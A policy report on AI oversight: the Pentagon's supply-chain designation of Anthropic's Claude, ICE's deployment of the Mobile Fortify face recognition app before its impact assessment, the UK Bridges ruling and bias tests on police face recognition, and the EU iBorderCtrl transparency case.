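The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also criticised how the Pentagon reached its conclusion. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If it had seen Michael's memorandum in advance, it could have explained that it had no access to delivered models, which would have resolved the main concern. The government later filed its entire record publicly, so secrecy can hardly have been the reason for withholding it.

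The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He said none were reasonably available, but Judge Lin found no sign in the record that anyone had examined any. Obvious options would have been to limit Claude to tasks on which it had tested well, or to test each new version for longer before deploying it.

A security assessor often has good reasons to withhold some material from a supplier. For example, disclosing an intelligence report about a foreign saboteur could help the saboteur. But most of this assessment consisted of claims about how a product works, which the supplier was best placed to correct. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon later reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June. By then, the Pentagon had been enforcing the designation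 for three months, except for the parts the California court had suspended.

### The position in late November 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company says the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation and turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach any government contractor.

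The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department.

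## Mobile Fortify: face recognition deployed before its impact assessment was finished

The British military rules put the ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, but outsiders cannot check whether a team followed them. Civilian agencies in the United States have to publish more about their AI, so outsiders can follow a case in which the review came late. In May 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents began identifying people with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a face with government photographs. Eight months later, ICE had not finished the impact assessment that federal policy requires before deployment.

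### What the federal policy requires

The policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued it on 3 April 2025. It does not cover national security systems, which have their own rules.

AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses, including biometric identification in law enforcement, meet this definition. A tool can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

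Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for the outcomes expected in real use and plan how to reduce the risks | Performance |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, benefits and effects on privacy and civil rights, get an independent review, and have someone sign for the risk | Ethics |
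| Monitoring | Look for damage to performance and security, and for violations of privacy or civil rights | Security and ethics |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | Performance |
| Human oversight | Make people accountable and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe | Safety and ethics |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, where appropriate | Ethics |
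| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Ethics |

Monitoring is the only practice that mentions security. Agencies handle most security questions separately, through the authorisation that federal information systems need before they operate. A system can therefore have its security authorisation while its ethical review is unfinished.

None of the seven practices requires an explanation. A person who appeals should get a human review, but the agency does not have to reveal which photograph or record the system matched. OMB asks for little more elsewhere in the memorandum, saying only that agencies' policies should aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible".

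The deadline for the impact assessment is ambiguous. Agencies must complete the assessment before they deploy a high-impact tool, but they had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. That grace period makes sense for tools that were already running in April 2025, but it is much harder to justify for Mobile Fortify, which ICE started using a month after OMB issued the memorandum.

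### Determinations, pilots and waivers

An agency can avoid some or all of these practices in three ways. If OMB presumes that a tool is high-impact, an official can determine, in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, that it does not meet the definition. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer certifies it, and people can opt in or out where possible. The chief AI officer can waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must recertify the waiver every year.

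Each of these has a legitimate use. For example, a small pilot may be the only way to learn how well face matching works under street lighting. But in every case, the agency that wants the tool makes the decision. The main check is that agencies must publish a summary and justification of each determination and waiver, as far as the law allows.

An agency must safely stop using a high-impact tool that does not comply. But the memorandum gives the public no rights, so someone ICE scans cannot use it to demand that ICE stop.

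### How the app reached the street

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) built the app. CBP and ICE are both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, CBP adapted technology from ports of entry while Joe Biden was president, and at first only Border Patrol agents near the southern border used it. A DHS spokeswoman, however, said the app was developed under the Trump administration.

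DHS carried out one early review, a privacy threshold analysis, which is a screening form used to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* dates the form to February 2025, but a letter to DHS from EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, and 24 other groups gives the date as 12 May 2025.

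According to the form, an agent photographs someone, and the app searches for the face in CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints to search a second database. The app may return a name, date of birth, family relationships, and possible citizenship or overstay status. Agents do not ask for consent or give notice. CBP keeps the pictures and the location of the encounter for 15 years, even if the app finds no match or the person is a US citizen.

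The privacy officers of both agencies concluded that the app required a privacy impact assessment, but then decided that existing documents were sufficient. One was a 2019 assessment of an ICE database, which covered biometrics from people under investigation or subject to removal. EPIC objected that agents can point Mobile Fortify at anyone they meet.

The public learned of the app in June 2025, when the news site 404 Media published leaked emails. DHS first listed it in its public inventory of AI uses in late January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the inventory classified the app as high-impact and in use since May 2025. ICE was still working on the impact assessment and had not identified the potential impacts. It also had no finished monitoring protocols, fail-safe or appeal process. According to MeriTalk, the independent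 evaluation and operator training were also unfinished.

By then, the app had been used more than 100,000 times, according to officials. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) write in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that it was integral to Operation Metro Surge, an immigration campaign in Minnesota that the city of Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

### What a match can establish

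Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for stored photographs. A match means a stored face was similar enough to pass a threshold. How often matches are wrong depends on the software, the quality of the photograph and the people agents choose to scan.

Suppose an app finds 90% of the people whose photographs are in its database and wrongly matches 1% of the people whose photographs are not. CBP first uses it on 10,000 travellers in an airport queue, and ICE then uses it on 10,000 people in the street. (All these figures are invented.)

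| | Airport queue | Street |
|---|---|---|
| People in the database | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct matches | 8,100 | 900 |
| People not in the database | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong matches | 10 | 90 |
| Share of matches that are wrong | 0.1% | 9% |

The software is the same in both places, but a match in the street is about 70 times as likely to be wrong. Street photographs also tend to be worse, which would raise the error rates themselves. A larger database reduces missed matches, because it contains more of the people agents meet, but increases false matches, because it also contains more lookalikes. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the app draws on 1.2 billion images.

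Even a correct match only links a face to a record. Whether that tells the agent if the person is allowed to be in the country depends on whether the record is accurate and up to date. Someone who has become a citizen since the photograph was taken might still appear under an old visa. The absence of a match is even weaker evidence, since a citizen by birth may have no photograph in the system.

The stored photograph, its date, the similarity score and a warning about poor image quality would be useful to an agent, who could compare them with the person and their documents. An explanation showing which parts of the face mattered most would not help much.

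A version of the app for local police seems to do the reverse. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* describes an ICE privacy document from September 2025 under which officers receive a text message. The message contains either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. This helps confidentiality, because a stolen phone would reveal very little, but it gives the officer in the street almost no way to judge whether the match is right.

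ICE's mobile devices are part of Mobile Fortify's attack surface. According to Biometric Update's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets*, DHS's inspector general found that ICE had not applied required security settings to about 73% of these devices.

### The department's case and its critics

DHS defends the app as a lawful way to verify identity and immigration status accurately. Officials told reporters that it speeds up arrests and that agents now detain fewer people who have legal status. If that is true, it is a substantial ethical benefit, because a citizen without papers might be released after ten seconds instead of held for hours.

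In June 2026, La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* reported the department's position that agents must confirm the app's results by other means, and that the results are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement. This seems inconsistent with the app's classification as high-impact, because OMB's definition requires a system's output to be a principal basis for action. The department could later use the same position to justify removing the app from that category.

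The critics dispute that agents treat matches this way. EPIC cites 404 Media reporting that agents may treat a match as definitive even when other evidence contradicts it. The letter contrasts this with CBP's own practice of checking identity documents when there is a problem with a match, and with a 2023 DHS directive that forbids using face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement. It also mentions a citizen whom ICE wrongly considered deportable after "biometric confirmation of his identity". That case was reported in April 2025, before ICE is recorded as using the app, so it illustrates the danger of trusting biometrics but doesn't show that Mobile Fortify was at fault.

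Critics also object that even a perfectly accurate app would let agents identify protesters, and EPIC fears that this would discourage people from protesting. According to Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*, the plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in Illinois in January 2026 argue that the app goes far beyond the biometric collection Congress has allowed. The same month, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to ban the app except at ports of entry.

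ICE could settle part of the dispute by using its own records to count how many people agents scanned, how many the app matched, and how often agents released a matched person who produced a passport. The memorandum's impact assessment has to compare a tool's benefits with the agency's existing process. That comparison should include figures to support the claim that fewer people with legal status are detained.

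### What an earlier review could have changed

Before May 2025, reviewers could have asked for a test on phone photographs taken in the street in poor light. They could have required agents to accept a valid passport over a match. In the invented example, if two thirds of the 90 wrongly matched people carried proof of identity, this rule would leave 30 mistakes uncorrected. Reviewers could also have questioned why CBP needs to keep an unmatched citizen's photograph for 15 years.

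A late review can still change the rule on passports, but it is less able to repair past harm. CBP could delete the photographs and locations it now holds from more than 100,000 uses, but it cannot undo a wrongful arrest. An agency will also find it much harder to conclude that it should not have a tool after training its staff to use it and coming to rely on it.

If ICE thought the matter was urgent, it could reasonably have piloted the app in one field office for three months before using it on the scale of Operation Metro Surge. During the pilot, agents could have checked every match against fingerprints or documents before detaining anyone. This would have given agents the app quickly and given the assessors real error rates.

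An early review would not have been enough without the power to stop deployment. Privacy officers looked at the app at about the time ICE adopted it and recognised that it needed an assessment, but the deployment went ahead on the basis of old paperwork. The independent reviewer under OMB's memorandum also works for the agency and can only comment, while another official accepts the risk. A tool like this one should be reviewed before its first use on the public and again whenever its use changes, and deployment should depend on the review's approval. Moving the app from a border crossing to a city street, or giving it to local police, is a change of use even if the software stays the same.

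### After the deadline

DHS had not published an updated inventory by 3 April 2026. A partial government shutdown had affected the department for more than 50 days, although agencies had known about the deadline for a year. In June, La Nación still described the analysis of the app's effects as unfinished. If that description was up to date, the memorandum required ICE to stop using the app.

DHS updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had generally filled in the risk management sections for its high-impact tools. Mobile Fortify was not among the four tools that DHS had retired. A completed field shows only that an agency reports having done something, not what an assessment found, when ICE finished it, or whether the app changed as a result. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026)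 still judged in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

In June, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) reported that some local forces already had the app. More than 1,000 local agencies could eventually qualify for access.

A revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that it keeps a ban on arrests, searches and seizures that rely solely on AI output. However, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including the bans, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated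 AI policy* that these waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices and never expire.

Courts may set a firmer limit, because no chief AI officer can waive the constitution. On 6 November, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue a detective who had allegedly relied on a face match alone to arrest him for cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The case concerns a local police force and a different system, and it has not reached trial.

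### How other agencies met the deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the results of an inquiry to 28 agencies in April 2026.

| Agency | High-impact AI and what happened to it |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all the compliance fields for 90 deployed tools; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; one tool |
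| NASA | Reported compliance for its one tool, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review unfinished |
| State | Retired one tool; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one tool as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact tool did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both its deployed tools as not high-impact |
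| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Had published no update |

The result at Veterans Affairs suggests that a year was long enough even for an agency with many tools. But medical products such as its aids for reading breast exams probably come with more test evidence than a new policing app, which would have made the work easier.

Waivers were rare. Agencies had little reason to ask for them when they could avoid all seven practices by reclassifying a tool. The Energy Department used a waiver to skip the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact.

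Some reclassifications are sensible. The two Energy Department tools were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, and few people would want an impact assessment for drafting emails. DHS reclassified many more uses. In January it listed 51 as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". In an earlier inventory, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, the department first classified 33% of its uses in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, then reduced this to about 20% after downgrading several immigration tools.

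DHS usually argues that such tools merely support a human decision, but Froude (2026) responds in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that nobody can unsee an AI system's output. Her example is border surveillance towers that alert agents when they detect a person. DHS says the towers only report detections, but agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

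Her argument about the towers is convincing, but if it were applied to every tool that influences someone, almost any search engine would count as high-impact, and assessors would have less time for the dangerous systems. A better test is whether officers would decide differently without the tool's output. An agency could give 200 past cases to officers who have not seen the tool's answers and compare their decisions with the originals. If a large share of the decisions changed, it would be hard to describe the tool as mere support.

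The July inventory shows that a review can also disappear after it has begun. CBP downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the risk management entries it had already completed. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to a pilot, although DHS recorded it as operational since September 2025, and deleted its entries too. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised one screening tool to high-impact. Agencies should have to keep the old entries when they reclassify a tool, so that readers can see which safeguards have lapsed.

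### What the inventory revealed

The inventory showed that Mobile Fortify was in official use, when that use began, which safeguards were missing, and that the Japanese company NEC supplied the app. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* points out that it did not show how the app, the databases behind it and later enforcement decisions were connected. Congress's audit office found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the entries include little about how well the enforcement tools perform, so an agency can meet the publication rule without disclosing how often its app is wrong.

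There is no public sign that disclosing any of this harmed security. An attacker could use the supplier's name to look for known weaknesses in its products. The lack of monitoring protocols is a little more sensitive, since it suggests that ICE might be slow to notice misuse. Knowing that the impact assessment was unfinished would not help an attacker. People could already see agents holding phones up to faces, and the leaked emails had revealed the app seven months before DHS listed it.

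Agencies can also publish information while protecting sensitive details. The Justice Department says in its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it withheld some information sensitive to law enforcement, using the standard for freedom of information requests, and preferred to release part of an entry rather than none. ICE could do the same by keeping its matching thresholds and network design secret while publishing the number of scans, how many produced matches and how many of those matches proved wrong.

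## Supplier secrecy in court: police face recognition and a border lie detector

NEC, which supplied Mobile Fortify, also makes the face recognition software that South Wales Police began trying out on crowds in 2017. The company would not release details of the software's training data, so nobody outside it could check those data for bias. In 2020, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that this secrecy did not excuse the police from finding out whether the software was biased before they used it. Three years later, in a case about public access to research documents, the EU's highest court let a research agency withhold parts of the ethics and legal reports on an automated lie detector for borders, also to protect commercial interests.

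### How South Wales Police scanned crowds

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes a system called AFR Locate. Police mounted cameras on vans or posts, and the software picked out faces from the live video and compared them with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The list could include people wanted on warrants, missing people and people "of possible interest" for intelligence. If a face was similar enough to a photograph on the list, an officer compared the two pictures and could send colleagues to speak to the person. The software immediately deleted the biometric data of everyone else. In about 50 deployments, it may have scanned 500,000 faces, most of them of people of no interest to the police.

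Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near police face recognition cameras twice. On one of those days, in a Cardiff shopping street just before Christmas 2017, the system produced ten possible matches, two of which were wrong, and the police made two arrests. Bridges challenged the use of the system in court. He lost in a lower court in 2019 but won on three of five grounds on appeal.

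According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020), the judges found that officers had too much discretion over where to use the system and whom to put on a watchlist. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient because it assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life. The force had also breached its equality duty. However, the judges considered the use of the system proportionate, since its potential benefits were great and its effect on Bridges was minor.

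### A duty to find out

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to consider how their policies could affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. The inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, found institutional racism in the police and led to the duty. An authority has to consider these effects before it adopts a policy and for as long as the policy lasts. It must take reasonable steps to get any necessary information it lacks, and it cannot pass the duty to anyone else.

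The duty concerns the process and does not require a particular outcome. A force could find a small bias, consider it seriously and then use the software without breaching the duty, although other discrimination laws might prohibit its use.

The lower court had held that the police had no reason to investigate because nobody had shown the software to be biased. The appeal judges said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty is meant to stop authorities from missing problems they haven't looked for. They rejected the idea that a trial of the software needs less scrutiny, and thought a trial made it more important to get the relevant information beforehand or while it was running.

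### The evidence about bias

The police pointed out that two people, at least one of them an officer, had to agree before anyone acted on an alert. The judges answered that people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers. In any case, the force cannot learn from a human check whether its software is biased.

The force also relied on figures from one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts and concluded that he had seen no bias. Of the alerts, 208 were false, and 98.5% of the people wrongly matched were "white north European", almost the same share as among the correct matches. Alerts for women were wrong more often than alerts for men (82% against 66%), partly because the software kept matching women to two people on the watchlists with very generic features.

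His figures left out everyone who had passed the cameras without triggering an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people outside the "white north European" group. If 100,000 people passed the cameras and 500 of them were outside that group, the false alert rate for those 500 was 0.6%, about three times everyone else's. If 10,000 of them were outside the group, the rate was 0.03%, about an eighth of everyone else's. Edgell's figures fit both possibilities. The force could not recover the missing numbers because it had deleted the data to protect people's privacy, so it needed to test the software another way.

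Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave expert evidence for Bridges. He explained that face recognition software can have a high error rate for groups that are poorly represented in its training data, and that the police did not know what NEC's training data contained. Paul Roberts, who worked for an NEC subsidiary, replied that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He said the data's exact make-up, scale and sources were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances were not enough to rule out bias, but accepted that without the data he could not say whether the software discriminated.

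In paragraph 199 of the judgment, the judges declined to choose between the experts. They wrote that NEC's refusal "may be understandable", but that it did not enable the police to meet their own duty. The force had never tried to check, either directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

The court said there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, and it did not order NEC to disclose anything. It left the police to work out how to investigate software that the supplier would not open to inspection.

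### Testing software without opening it

Jain's approach was to examine the training data. But even a balanced training set does not guarantee equal error rates, and a tester can measure those rates without seeing the data. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, did this in 2022 with a later version of NEC's software. Mansfield (2023) explains how in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*.

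The laboratory recruited about 400 volunteers, mostly through acting agencies, and recorded their age, sex and ethnicity. The volunteers walked past police cameras during live deployments in London and Cardiff, and the testers scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to record every pass. The testers therefore knew how many people in each demographic group had passed the cameras, which Edgell did not. They then replayed the video through the software using their own watchlists. They put the volunteers on the watchlist to measure how often the software recognised people. For false alerts, they removed the volunteers and used 178,000 custody photographs of other people.

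The very long watchlist produced enough errors to study. In about 4,000 passes, the software made 12 false matches at its default threshold of 0.6, a rate of 0.3%. With a list of 10,000 people, which is 17.8 times shorter, the expected rate would be about 0.017%, or one in 6,000 passes. The testers would probably have seen one false match or none with the shorter list, and learned nothing about differences between groups.

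The software recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes, with rates of 83% for Black women and 91% for Asian women. The gap between Black women and everyone else fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual limit of 0.05). The 12 false matches involved seven people, none of them White, although White volunteers made up 45% of the passes. Mansfield judged these numbers too small to show a significant imbalance. At a looser threshold of 0.56, the imbalance was clear, with false matches for 22 Black, eight Asian and three White volunteers. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher.

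The software made too few errors at 0.6 to show whether it treats groups equally. But the public benefits when errors are rare. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports that only ten of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were false.

None of this shows whether the version used on Bridges was biased. Earlier versions were much less accurate, recognising about 72% of people on the watchlist and producing a false alert for about one passer-by in 1,000.

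### A clear bias in the national database

Police also use face recognition after a crime, comparing a still from CCTV or a phone with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Another company, Cognitec, supplies the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test in which the software searched for matches to photographs of the same volunteers among about 180,000 images.

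The table shows how often the software found the right person when that person was in the test database, and how often it returned at least one wrong person when the right person was not in it. All figures are percentages.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
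| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate of wrong matches for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for White people. The exact ratio is uncertain because there were very few errors for White people, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, which would probably make wrong matches more common at any given threshold.

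A wrong match could make a suspect of someone in the database who resembles the person in the CCTV picture. The laboratory notes that the mix of people the police search for can affect who ends up on the lists of possible matches more than the software's bias does.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no wrong matches in the test, but it found only 87% of the Black people it should have found, compared with 98% of the Asian people. A missed match may benefit a suspect, but it can also keep a family from finding a missing relative.

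### What the police did with the results

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned this test in winter 2023, more than three years after the *Bridges* judgment. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that police raised the threshold after the laboratory found the bias in 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change that November, then lowered the threshold again the same month after feedback from forces. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had complained that the higher threshold produced fewer potential suspects.

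The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias a year later. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The report became public that December. In this case, the authorities had obtained the evidence that the *Bridges* court wanted, and they themselves kept it from outsiders.

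The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) defends the system by saying that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match and look for other evidence. A later report by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, weakens that defence. According to Biometric Update, investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and about a third of officers did not know that a match falls short of the legal requirement for evidence of identification. The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. HMICFRS's announcement, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, adds that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate matches.

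The Home Office has chosen software from a third company, Idemia, to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. But the test photographs were mostly of good quality, and the laboratory warns that poorer images may need a different threshold. The campaign group Big Brother Watch responded to the inspectorate's report by complaining that police were still using the older software at biased settings.

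### A threshold borrowed from the wrong product

Essex Police scanned crowds with software from another supplier, Corsight. *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*, published by Biometric Update, reports that the force had promised to set the threshold "at 0.6 or above" to keep false matches equal across groups, but that figure came from the test of NEC's software. Each product calculates similarity in its own way, so a threshold that is fair for one may not be fair for another. The force later paused deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

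The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) provided the force with figures for the right product. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and produced one false alert per 5,700 passes with a list of 18,000. The differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant. At a threshold of 50, the differences in false alerts were significant, and the laboratory judged the software inequitable with the same watchlist.

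Cambridge researchers also tested the system for Essex Police, using paid actors. At the same threshold of 55, it recognised only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. The laboratory had used its 2022 video from London and Cardiff, so different cameras and street conditions may explain much of the gap. A buyer therefore needs a test with its own equipment as well as a laboratory result.

### The lie detector at the border

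The EU spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project on technology for border checks. Travellers would answer questions from home in front of a webcam, and software would judge from their faces whether they were lying. *iBorderCtrl*, an account by Patrick Breyer, a German politician who sued for the project's documents, says that the developers themselves do not know what the system treats as signs of deception. Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, opposes the technology. Independent scientists also doubt that anyone can detect lies from tiny facial movements.

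In November 2018, he asked for the project's documents, including its ethics and legal reports. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, released one document in full and another in part, according to *EU*, a statement by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that supported him. The agency withheld the rest to protect the companies' commercial interests.

EU law on access to documents allows this unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. In 2021, the EU's General Court partly annulled the agency's decision. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, explains that the agency had not fully examined the request for documents about the project's authorisation and had released too little about how the project was carried out.

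The General Court ruled that Breyer was entitled to passages on the reliability, ethics and legality of automated lie detection in general. The agency could withhold the parts of the same reports that dealt with iBorderCtrl's own legality, false positives, risk of discrimination and safeguards, which are the parts an ethical reviewer would most want to read. The agency then released many documents with heavy redactions.

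### Why the public interest did not prevail

Breyer appealed for full access. He accepted that commercial interests covered some of the documents, but argued that the public interest outweighed them. The EU Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023.

| Breyer's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The EU had paid for the whole project | Public funding can create a genuine interest in access, but is too general a reason to override confidentiality |
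| Scientists, the media and the public had an interest in the documents | The argument failed, although the General Court was wrong to think that confidential access for EU institutions and governments could satisfy a public interest |
| The technology could harm fundamental rights | The General Court was wrong to rely on the participants' duty to respect those rights, because a duty does not prove compliance |

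The General Court's two errors did not change the result, because it had added those points only for completeness. The General Court had also held that the project's arrangements for publishing results met the scientific and public interest. According to ARTICLE 19, the Court of Justice considered Breyer's reasons too general to show that the need for transparency was "particularly pressing".

The courts' reliance on published results is the weakest part of this reasoning. A summary published after the project ends comes too late for anyone who thinks the research should not go ahead, and it helps little if the researchers never measured the errors that matter. The ruling did set some limits on secrecy. ARTICLE 19 notes that only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project can count as trade secrets, that results are not automatically secret, and that the public can request documents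 while a project is still running.

The agency also argued that disclosure could damage the participants' reputations, and that comments taken out of context could put them under pressure. Protecting a design from competitors is a much better reason for secrecy than protecting its owner from criticism. An ethics report that describes a serious problem will usually harm someone's reputation, so the agency's argument about reputations would justify withholding the most important reports.

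### What is known of the ethical review

According to Breyer's account of the documents, the project's ethics work addressed human dignity, privacy, discrimination, the stigmatisation of groups and "function creep", the gradual use of a tool for new purposes. It covered both the research and possible later use at borders. The public cannot read the reviewers' conclusions about the lie detector itself or the safeguards they required. The European Commission has defended the project by citing an independent external ethics evaluation that it refuses to release.

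The most important gap may be the lack of research on the tool's errors. Breyer reports that the responsible EU commissioner, answering his parliamentary questions, conceded that the project had not evaluated the tool's error rate or whether it was higher for some groups. A lie detector that was right 80% of the time would wrongly flag 20,000 of every 100,000 honest travellers. Without error rates, reviewers can list wrongful accusation as a risk but cannot judge whether it is acceptable.

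In April 2021, Breyer's supporters and critics of the project learned more about it after someone reconstructed passages that the Commission had blacked out in its communications plan. The project's partners had written that using the technology at borders would need a new legal basis, and they planned to approach legislators and border authorities to encourage such reforms. The Commission had publicly described iBorderCtrl as research with no plans to deploy a working system. A reviewer who knew about the partners' plans would have had good reason to assess the effects on real travellers before the project ended. The ineffective redaction was also a security failure.

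### Why the two cases ended differently

To win, Bridges only had to show that the police had not done enough to find out about bias. He did not need to see NEC's secrets, so the judges did not have to weigh his interest in the training data against the company's. But Breyer was asking for the documents themselves, which the law protected unless he could show a stronger public interest.

South Wales Police had already scanned hundreds of thousands of faces, whereas iBorderCtrl was still a research project when Breyer made his request. The European courts gave weight to iBorderCtrl's early stage, but the English judges thought early inquiry was especially important. The English approach is more useful for ethical review, because reviewers can change a design much more easily before an authority has bought it.

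An authority could comply with both rulings and still tell the public very little. For example, the police could test software thoroughly, consider the results and keep them confidential, as they did for a year with the national database. Neither ruling settles the separate dispute over whether a person can demand an explanation of a decision despite a company's trade secrets.

### What to secure before buying

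The British tests suggest that a buyer can protect most of a supplier's secrets and still test for bias if it negotiates the necessary access before signing, when it has much more leverage.

The buyer needs a working copy of the exact version it will use, with permission to run thousands of searches, change the threshold and record every similarity score. A licence that bans benchmarking or caps the number of queries could prevent such testing. The testers do not need the source code or training data. Since so many queries could help someone copy the model, the contract can require an independent laboratory to run the tests on an isolated computer and delete the software afterwards.

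The laboratory should also keep the test photographs from the supplier, because they show volunteers and people the police have arrested, and because a supplier that obtained them could train its software to do well on the test. A small police force could hardly recruit 400 volunteers for every purchase, but it could use a shared national collection, as the British tests have done since 2022, and add a smaller trial with its own cameras.

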